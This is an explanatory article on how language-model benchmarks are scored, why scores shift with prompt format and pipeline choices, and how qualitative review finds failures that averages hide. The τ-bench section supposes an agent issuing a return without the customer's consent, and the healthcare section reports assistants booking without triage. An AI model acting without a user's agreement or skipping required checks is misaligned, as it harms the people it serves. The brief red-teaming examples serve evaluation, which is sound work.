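# Benchmark Scores and Qualitative Evaluation of Language Models in Real Applications

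## What does a benchmark score report, and what is qualitative evaluation?

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers train it to predict the next token in large amounts of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such products needs a way to tell better models from worse ones.

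The usual way to evaluate a language model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a reference height. The other way is qualitative evaluation, in which people read, describe and classify a model's output instead of relying only on a preset score.

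### From one test item to a score

A benchmark might include the multiple-choice question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" The options are (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon, and the answer key lists B. A program puts the question, the options and an instruction to finish with a letter into a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model outputs a statement that nitrogen accounts for about 78 percent of dry air, followed by "so the answer is B".

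The program now has to find the answer inside the reply. It might look for a capital letter after the words "answer is", find B, compare it with the key and record a grade of 1. If the model had written only "That would be nitrogen", the same rule would have found no letter and recorded a 0 for a correct answer.

After the last item the program averages the grades. With n items and a grade g for each, the calculation is

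score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The result is an aggregate score, one number that summarises a model's performance on many items. MMLU, a widely cited benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A model that answers 12,638 of them correctly scores 90.0 percent.

Strictly, that figure describes one model on one list of questions. Using it to predict performance on new questions of the same kind requires further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. The prediction is justified if the test items are independent of the model (the developers did not train it on them), are drawn independently from one population of questions, and are numerous enough for the average to be stable. The first assumption is questionable for language models, because they are trained on large parts of the internet and evaluators often cannot tell what was in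 a model's training data. A broader claim, such as that the model "understands chemistry", also requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

### How a grader decides

A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output is good. Multiple-choice letters are easy to grade. Most useful outputs are longer, and two good answers can have almost no words in common, so evaluators have developed several methods for grading them.

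| Method | What the grader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the answer with the key, character by character | Key "B", answer "B": pass |
| Text overlap, such as BLEU | Counts word sequences that the output shares with a reference text | A translation shares six of its seven words with a human translation |
| Unit tests | Runs the model's code on known cases | A sorting function receives 3, 1, 2 and must return 1, 2, 3 |
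| Rubric | Checks the output against a written list of criteria | "States the refund amount": yes. "Says when the money will arrive": no |
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt | A reader prefers the second of two summaries |

BLEU, a metric for machine translation, can score a wrong translation above a correct one. It combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. If the reference is "The train will leave within five minutes", the correct translation "The train will leave in five minutes" gets a BLEU score of about 0.49. "The train will not leave within five minutes", which means the opposite, gets 0.50. A BLEU score normally covers a whole test set, where such errors partly cancel out, but the metric still compares only word sequences and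 not their meaning.

Unit tests come closer to measuring what a user wants, since code that runs correctly is useful however it is written. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking those that already worked. Rubrics and pairwise comparisons can assess tone, clarity and other qualities that no simple program can check. They need a human grader or an LLM judge (a language model that does the grading), and either can make mistakes.

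### How benchmarks became the standard

Shared tests are older than language models. *More than Marketing?* (2024) traces them to measurements of computer hardware, which helped buyers choose from an increasingly varied market. In pattern recognition, Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of later tests in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed his dataset to other researchers.

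Benchmark scores took a long time to catch on. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled a small language technology community that relied on long-term funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Its members judged one another's systems by demonstration, and one recalled the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

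That was a qualitative evaluation, and not a very demanding one. It gave a funder little help in telling progress from promises, of which there had been many. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. In the late 1980s, Freiesleben and Zezulka write, DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, which *More than Marketing?* credits IBM with developing. Researchers worked on the same concrete problem with the same public training data, and evaluators measured the results on data withheld from all of them. Because the tests took few resources to run, researchers could run them often, keep the changes that raised the score and drop the rest.

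In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and started what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls a "deep learning revolution". Language-model developers continued the practice of competing on public scores.

There are good reasons for the habit. An automated benchmark costs much less than a panel of experts, and a developer can run it again after every change. Everyone can also test every model on the same items with the same grader. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that the most dependable result of benchmarking has been the ranking of models rather than their scores. His best evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When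 they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Absolute accuracies, however, do not replicate even between similar datasets. Hardt does not claim that rankings are as reliable for language-model benchmarks that pool many tasks, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

### Testing a model and testing an application

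Hardt's argument is about models, but in practice people use applications. An application is a model running with its instructions, tools, data and users. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, gives the example of an assistant that cancels orders. Its developers want to know whether it selects the correct order and whether it waits for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is little help with either, because the benchmark doesn't involve the shop's systems.

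A similar assistant might handle refund requests for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The assistant can look up customers and orders, read the refund policy, issue a refund and pass the conversation to a member of staff. Under the policy, it must confirm who the customer is and check that the order qualifies, then state what it is about to do and wait for an explicit yes. If a request is beyond its powers, it must pass the conversation to a member of staff.

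Several of these rules appear in the retail half of τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents (models that act through tools over many steps). A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one script, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves her the most money. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for facts that the customer needed, such as the sum of $54.04. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, and the grade does not depend on how the conversation got there.

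This makes grading fast and consistent, but it leaves a gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might issue the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm it. The database would look as it should and the grade would be 1, even though the agent had broken a rule that protects customers from actions they did not agree to. This is a contextual failure, which is an output that passes the test's scoring rule but is wrong, unsafe or useless in the setting where it is used.

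Adding more graders can narrow the gap. Anthropic's example test for a refund to a frustrated customer checks the final state of the ticket and the refund, requires a call to the identity-check tool, limits the conversation to ten turns, and uses a rubric to grade empathy and clarity. But people can only write checks for failures they have thought of.

### Reading, trying and asking

Finding the failures that nobody had thought of is a large part of what qualitative evaluation is for. It takes four main forms.

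In expert review, people who know a field judge outputs by the field's own standards. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' solutions. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends this as a model for other professions. For the refund assistant, the expert might be an experienced member of the support team.

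Hands-on testing means using the system to see how it behaves, often while trying to make it fail (red teaming). In a pilot programme, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, told red teamers to get a television assistant to reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. Someone testing the refund assistant might claim to be the customer's husband.

A transcript is the full record of one run, including messages, tool calls and results. Reading it can reveal why a run failed, or that a pass was undeserved. *AI Evals* describes a support agent that escalates refunds to a human exactly as the policy requires. A grader built from the policy would pass this agent, and a reviewer might only notice how frustrating the process is for customers after reading a few conversations.

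User studies have a system's intended users try it. In the same pilot, NIST had ordinary testers plan a meal or a trip with an assistant and then fill in a questionnaire. One question was how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, with space to explain why.

Qualitative evaluation is slow and scales badly. Anthropic lists reviewer fatigue and differences between reviewers among the weaknesses of transcript reading. These weaknesses can make benchmarks seem objective and human readers seem subjective by comparison.

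### Judgement on both sides

That contrast does not hold for how people build benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues point out that humans first choose the tasks, data and metrics, and only the execution proceeds without them. (They call a benchmark "qualitative" whenever a human takes part in the test itself, a broader use of the word than the one here.) For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote each customer script, ran an agent on it, examined the record and reworded the script until they believed only one outcome was possible. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with few or no successes. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that even after later revisions the original still contains unsolvable tasks and answer keys with no single right answer.

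Choosing a scoring rule also takes judgement. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. With the bugs fixed and less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95 percent. Anyone who took the first score as an objective fact about the model was badly misled, and a person had to look at the details to discover the problems.

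Qualitative findings can also be turned into numbers. *AI Evals* describes a procedure in which reviewers write free-text notes on what went wrong in each transcript, group similar notes into categories, and count the failures in each category. In the NIST pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. One question was whether the application had broken its rules on what to reveal and what to withhold. The calibrated answers were 49 "yes" and 218 "no", and the non-calibrated answers included 111 "unable to determine". Counting made the answers easier to summarise and compare, but each answer was still an annotator's judgement.

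### Sensitivity and bias

Scores and human verdicts can both go wrong, and a bathroom scale shows two different ways. Suppose a man who weighs 70 kilos moves his scale around the bathroom and steps on it in five places. It reads 69.1, 71.2, 70.4, 68.8 and 70.5. His weight has not changed; the readings scatter with the unevenness of the floor. Sensitivity, in this sense, is how much a score changes when something irrelevant to the ability changes, such as the wording of the prompt. (Medical statisticians use the same word for the share of true cases that a test detects, which is a different thing.)

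Now suppose that another scale reads 72 wherever he puts it, which is always two kilos too high. This consistent error in one direction is called bias, in the statistical sense, not social prejudice. Averaging readings from many spots on the floor brings the first scale close to the true weight, but the second scale's average stays at 72 even after a thousand readings.

How much a bias matters depends on how the score is used. A scale that adds two kilos to everyone still shows which of two people is heavier, but it is unsuitable for calculating a dose of medicine. A benchmark's errors seldom affect all models equally. The rule that looked for a letter after "answer is" doesn't penalize a model that always writes those words, but on every run it lowers the score of a model that answers correctly in other words, such as "That would be nitrogen".

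## How much does a score change when only the form of the test changes?

Anyone testing a model has to choose how to format the questions. The label before a text might be "Passage:" or "PASSAGE -", and the answer options might be marked with letters or Roman numerals. These choices don't change which answer is right. Researchers rarely reported them because they assumed the effect on scores was small compared with the differences between models.

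### Seventy-six points from formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested that assumption with a tool called FormatSpread. The tool starts from a task's existing format, such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", and uses a hand-written grammar to generate equivalent formats. These keep the same fields, order and labels, and differ only in capitalization, the punctuation after a label, the spacing between fields and the numbering style.

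Running every format on every question would cost too much, so FormatSpread samples a set of formats and searches it the way a gambler might search a row of slot machines. It tries formats on small batches of questions and gives more questions to those that look most extreme so far. Half of the budget goes into finding the best format and half into finding the worst. The output is an interval from the lowest accuracy to the highest, and its width is the spread:

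spread = highest accuracy among the formats − lowest accuracy among the formats

The largest spread in scores that Sclar and colleagues found between prompt formats was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 points. The median is a better guide to an ordinary task than the 76 points quoted in later papers, and it is still more than enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. The effect persisted with larger models, instruction training and more solved examples in the prompt. Agreeing on one good format would not remove it either, because a format that suited one model often did not suit another.

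### Newer models, smaller changes

The models in that study are now outdated. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, ran a narrower experiment on newer ones. Many tests show the model a few solved examples before the real question, with a separator between them. Su and colleagues changed only that separator, trying 30 characters such as the comma, "#" and "&". On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of the models in first place by choosing the right character.

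GPT-4o had an even larger spread of 45.6 points, scoring 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?". Its average over all 30 characters was 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the worst result was about four standard deviations below the average. Most separators gave scores in a much narrower band, and few test authors would separate examples with a question mark. The gap between the best and worst scores can also grow but not shrink as researchers try more variants, so a spread from 30 characters is hard to compare with one from ten formats.

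In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed both the questions and their layout. They added typos and stray spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserted personas and emotional phrases, and had a model paraphrase the question. An LLM judge and three expert annotators checked samples of the altered questions and found all the crucial information intact in 99.8 percent of the cases they judged. A single change of this kind altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases.

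That may be less serious than it sounds, because two neighbours swapping places counts as a change. A rank correlation is more informative. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When the prompt contained no solved examples, putting quotation marks or line breaks around it gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original ranking. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91, which means the order changed only mildly.

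*Brittlebench* also includes a way to separate hard questions from unstable answers. Suppose two models each answer ten questions in ten different wordings, and both average 80 percent. The steady model gets the same eight questions right in every wording. The erratic model gets every question right in eight wordings and wrong in two. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variation in a model's results splits into two parts:

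total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. Romanou and colleagues call the share of it that lies within questions the brittleness score, which would be 0 for the steady model, whose variance is all between questions, and 1 for the erratic one. They measured scores of about one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They treat these figures as an upper bound because they ran each variant only once, so some of the variation within questions may be ordinary randomness in the models' output.

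The evidence from medicine is thinner. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded samples of 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and concluded that even minor variations in phrasing can alter clinical advice. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99 percent to 93–95 percent when the sentence structure changed. However, the study used old models, such as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, and the rewording did not always preserve the meaning. One of its examples of a synonym replaces "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) with "stethoscope". A different answer after such a substitution may not be the model's fault.

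### Is the model unstable, or the grader?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the reported instability came from the grading. Many evaluation programs grade multiple-choice tests by comparing how probable each option is as the model's continuation and taking the most probable one, without checking any answer the model writes. If a prompt leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", those probabilities may reveal little about which option it would go on to give. With this kind of grading, changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the order of four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

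To separate the two explanations, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Where they could, they graded the results both in the usual way and with an LLM judge that was given the correct answer. Under the usual method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.31 under the usual method to 0.92 with the judge.

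LLM judges have biases, which a later section covers, but human annotators checked 600 answers per benchmark in this study and their verdicts closely matched the judge's. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rankings were as stable with the usual grader, a program that recognises equivalent expressions, as with the LLM judge.

The result is weaker on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The human annotators found that all 12 templates led to the same verdict on just 52 percent of the GPQA questions they checked, compared with 86 percent for ARC-Challenge. One likely reason is that small models often guess on graduate-level science questions, and the wording can change the guess. These changes partly cancel out in an average over many questions, but they can still affect the answer a person gets when asking one question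 once.

This explanation fits the earlier FormatSpread results well, since Sclar and colleagues took their main results from option probabilities. It fits *Brittlebench* less well, because a typo in a question doesn't change the form in which the grader expects the answer. The most damaging word-level change still lowered the average score of every model in the main comparison by 6.5 to 9.4 points, so some of that drop must be a real loss of accuracy.

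The two studies found similar effects from paraphrasing. In *Brittlebench*, it lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by about one point or less, and GPT-5's by 5.7 points. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in both studies, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a machine's wording may be more uniform than a person's and therefore easier for models. Messages that customers write in a hurry are harder for models than the paraphrases in either study.

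Both studies also provide more evidence about small models than about the best ones. The strongest models Hua and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Romanou and colleagues included two frontier models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Averaged over the four types of change, the worst variant of each type lowered the score of Opus 4.5 by 2.6 points and that of GPT-5 by 5.1, compared with 11.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the loss Opus 4.5 suffered under the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The effect was smaller in Opus 4.5 than in any of the open-weight models, but a loss of 2.6 points still matters when two models are one point apart. These experiments cannot show whether the effect has shrunk further in the models of late 2026, which can reason at much greater length.

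### The rest of the pipeline

The prompt is only one of the things that someone has to choose before a model gets a score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They treat a benchmark as a chain of five stages, in which each stage works on the output of the one before:

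score = A(E(I(model, P(D))))

D is the dataset, and P turns it into prompts. I is inference, in which the model produces its output under limits on length and randomness. E extracts an answer from that output and scores it, and A combines the results into one number. The model is only one of six terms in this expression, and the other five can also change the score. The researchers measured some very large changes.

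| Benchmark and model | What the researchers changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Raised the output limit from 5 tokens to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | Stopped cutting off the output at the first line break | 0% | 85.9% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Compared the key with the start of the reply, not with all of it | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| CTI-Bench root-cause task, Gemma-4 | Counted unreadable answers as wrong instead of skipping them | 100% | 0.2% |

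GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent on SecEval without answering a single question. The service that hosted it rejected token limits below 16, so every request failed and returned an error message. The score came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the answer key.

Gemma-4's perfect score was just as uninformative. The program could read only two of its 1,000 answers, and both were correct. That is 100 percent of the readable answers but 0.2 percent of all answers, and neither figure measures how well the model can trace a software weakness to its cause. Gemma-4 scored 70.9 percent under a standardised pipeline that the researchers built.

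In the terms of the bathroom scale, these are cases of bias, so averaging many runs would not help.

Other choices, such as how to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, have no correct setting. When a program extracted the answers to RedSage-Bench from the models' text, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent and Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 percent. When the answers were scored by comparing option probabilities, Gemma-4 scored 86.6 percent and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 percent. An evaluator who distrusted option probabilities, following Hua and colleagues, would rank Qwen3.6 far ahead, while one who used them would rank Gemma-4 far ahead.

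Most effects were much smaller than these. Among the affected models, the median difference was 1.3 points between extraction rules and 2.8 points between text and option probabilities. Rankings were still fragile. Under the standardised pipeline, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose five places on one benchmark, fell five on another and did not move on the other six. The exception was GPT-5.4, which never moved more than one place. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that the standardised ranking is not the true one either. It depends on an LLM judge and on several choices that other evaluators could reasonably make differently.

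### One model, two scores

The same problem affects the most prominent tests of frontier models. ARC-AGI-3 (no relation to ARC-Challenge) is a benchmark of small interactive games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can build on its earlier work.

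ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached that score only with the adapted setup.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored at best 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's reasoning effort mattered more on the standard setup, where the score ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every effort level.

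OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8 percent in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* contrasts the benchmark's deliberately generic setup with commercial ones, which developers tune to each model. ARC Prize held that a setup without provider-specific settings makes for a fair comparison.

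Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. Keeping a model's reasoning changes what the system can do, unlike an irrelevant detail such as the choice of a separator, so the gap between the two scores is not sensitivity in the strict sense. A company that plans to build an application with OpenAI's own features will learn more from the adapted score, while someone comparing models from different developers under equal conditions needs the standard one.

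Comparing scores across setups can exaggerate a model's improvement. On a generic setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, a large gain of about 55 points. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with the 99.9 percent GPT-6 Astra reached on a different setup raises the apparent gain to 92 points. But The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, wrongly gives the setup all the credit. GPT-6 Astra needed two features of its setup to reach 99.9 percent, but by OpenAI's own account the same features only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, leaving it far below that level.

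### What a confidence interval covers

A score can also be off because the test contains only some of the questions that it might have contained. A model could be lucky or unlucky with the selection. Statisticians call this sampling error and estimate it with a short formula. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

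For a score of 80 percent on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, either way, from 76.5 to 83.5 percent. If evaluators drew many sets of 500 questions from the same population of questions and computed an interval for each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's average on the whole population.

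Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. With 100 questions and a score of 94 percent, the margin is 4.7 points, about as large as the drop that Alkaeed reported for each model. All five models dropped, however, which makes chance a less likely explanation. With the 14,042 questions of MMLU and a score of 70 percent, the margin is less than one point. The formula fails for scores at or near 0 or 100 percent. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100 percent. Su and colleagues cite a 2025 warning from Bowyer and colleagues that such standard methods can mislead on benchmarks with only a few hundred items.

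Few articles about benchmarks take the basic precaution of using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of these articles and found that 16 percent did, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

The interval does not cover the effects described above because its only inputs are p and n, which both come from one prompt in one setup. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on 500 questions with one format and 71 percent on the same questions with another. The intervals are 76.5 to 83.5 and 67 to 75, which do not overlap. Both are calculated correctly, but each describes only how the model would do on more questions in that format. Adding questions would narrow both intervals around two different numbers. On MMLU, the margin from sampling is under one point, while a change of separator moved the scores of small models by 18 to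 29 points.

Significance tests have the same limit. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B on 1,000 examples per task. When one model led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format. Both results were statistically significant in 76 percent of these reversals, so a careful researcher could have found either model significantly better, depending on the format. Berriche and colleagues tested whether the random selection of questions could explain the changes in their rankings. They redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, and every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7 percent of the draws.

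### What to report

Evaluators should run a test with several prompts and publish the range of scores along with the average. They should fix the set of prompts in advance and state how many there were, since the range grows with the number. They should not publish only the best result. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried 20 prompts on five random samples of questions. With Mistral-7B and 200 MMLU questions per sample, a different prompt scored highest on each sample. The highest score is therefore partly luck and will tend to be too high.

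The purpose of the score determines which variations belong in the set. The developers of the refund assistant from the previous section write its instructions and can keep the format that works, so they have no reason to test 29 separators they will never use. But they do not control how customers write, so their tests should include typos, missing punctuation and oddly worded requests, preferably taken from real messages rather than another model's paraphrases.

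Repeated runs are necessary because most applications let the model choose its words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. *Brittlebench* did not repeat runs, so its results cannot separate the effect of a new wording from the effect of asking again. (The next section explains a separate measure, how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts.) A useful result for the refund assistant might be an average of 82 percent over six sets of customer wordings, ranging from 77 to 85, with three runs of each set and a sampling margin of 3.4 points for 500 requests.

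The last item, the exact setup, is the one most often missing from published benchmarks. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation. They recommend publishing the full prompt, the output limits, the code or judge that extracts and scores the answers, the treatment of unreadable answers and the share of answers that were unreadable. For a commercial model, evaluators should add its exact version and the time of the run. A high share of unreadable answers would have shown immediately that GPT-5.4's 0.3 percent and Gemma-4's 100 percent were misleading. Berriche and colleagues also advise keeping the raw outputs, so that anyone who doubts a scoring rule can apply a different one without rerunning the model.

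## What does an average score hide?

An evaluator who follows all of this advice still ends up with an average, and two applications with the same average can fail in very different ways.

### Two refund assistants

Suppose the online shop is choosing between two refund assistants, A and B. It tests both on 1,000 past requests. Of these, 800 are routine, 150 ask for a partial refund, and in 50 the customer's identity is in dispute, perhaps because the email address doesn't match the order. Each group is a slice, a subset of test cases that share a feature.

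| Type of request | Test cases | A passes | B passes | Share of live requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 96% | 92% | 60% |
| Partial refund | 150 | 84% | 90% | 20% |
| Disputed identity | 50 | 40% | 84% | 20% |
| Average, weighted by test cases | 1,000 | 91.4% | 91.3% | |
| Average, weighted by live requests | | 82.4% | 90.0% | |

To get the average, the shop multiplies each slice's score by the slice's share of the cases and adds the results. This gives 0.80 × 96 + 0.15 × 84 + 0.05 × 40 = 91.4 for A and 91.3 for B. The difference is one request in 1,000, far less than the sampling error, so the assistants look equally good. But A fails 30 of the 50 disputed-identity cases, and B fails 8.

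B's lead of 44 points on the disputed cases adds only 2.2 points to its average, because those cases have 5 percent of the weight. A's lead of 4 points on routine requests adds 3.2 points to its average. An assistant that failed every disputed case would lose only 5 points overall.

The last column of the table shows the mix of requests from the shop's customers. Weighting the scores by that mix lowers A to 82.4 percent and B to 90.0 percent, although neither assistant has changed. The 80/15/5 split isn't neutral either, because it came from whoever collected the test cases. A third option is to weight the three slices equally, which gives A 73.3 percent and B 88.7 percent.

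Software engineers call the mix of inputs that a system receives in real use its operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, argue that a benchmark cannot measure reliability if its mix differs from the users' mix. The shop can correct for this by weighting each slice's score to match the users' mix, without collecting a new test in the right proportions. The number of cases in a slice then affects only how precisely the shop knows that slice's score, so it could test 400 disputed cases and still give them a weight of 20 percent. With 50 cases, the sampling margins are about 14 points for A and 10 for B, which is narrow enough to tell 40 percent from 84 but too wide to separate closer scores.

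Models also perform unevenly across parts of published benchmarks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested 36 open-weight models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped questions by how similarly a model responded to them and calculated a figure called Harmony, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when performance is even across the groups. When they removed overly similar questions, accuracy hardly changed on high-Harmony benchmarks but often shifted significantly on low-Harmony ones such as PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

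Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend publishing Harmony next to accuracy, but it would not have helped the shop. With the three types of request as groups, Harmony is 0.38 for A and 0.37 for B, even though A's shortfall on disputed cases is 51 points and B's is 7. The scores are close because the formula measures how far each group lies from the average relative to the model's own typical spread. A table of scores for each type of request is more useful here.

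An average over several qualities can also hide a weakness. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as assistants that book appointments and manage prescriptions for simulated patients. A panel of LLM judges graded the conversations on six qualities, and the strongest model scored 4.25 out of 5 overall. One of the six was triage, or working out how urgent a patient's problem is. Pass rates for triage ranged from 32 percent for the weakest models to 88 percent for the strongest, so even the best failed about one conversation in eight. Often the assistant did what the patient asked, such as booking an appointment, without first asking about symptoms.

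### When one error is worse than another

Slices show where an application fails but not how badly. If a grader can only pass or fail answers, a medical answer with a typo in a drug's name gets the same 0 as one that recommends ten times the safe dose.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 queries on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Models with similar error rates differed in how quickly errors became rarer as severity increased. Error rates left 64.5 percent of the variation in this measure unexplained. Some of that may be noise, since Wang estimated it for each model from a limited number of errors, but the error rate is a poor guide to a model's worst errors.

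In medicine, doing nothing can also be a severe error. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Following the best system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 percent of cases, compared with 24.6 percent for the worst. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37 percent of cases. A grader that looked only for bad advice would have given it a perfect score.

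Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured how large a model's errors were and how much they varied between attempts. They used a task from a 2016 statistics competition, in which each entrant had to write one script to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets without seeing the data. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions and had it write 20 separate scripts. They expressed each script's typical error in standard deviations of the outcome. Statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

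Three of the scripts did not run. Eight had errors comparable to those of middle-ranking human entries. Five failed catastrophically, with errors of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, about 112 billion and about 219 billion standard deviations. The other four fell in between. The errors in the human experts' entries had a standard deviation of 0.029.

No single number describes these 20 scripts well. The pass rate is 85 percent if a script only has to run and 40 percent if it has to come close to the experts. The errors of the 17 working scripts average about 19 billion standard deviations in size, which is nothing like the error of any of them. The most dangerous script may be the one with an error of 3.07 standard deviations, because an analyst would notice a crash or an estimate in the billions but might believe this one.

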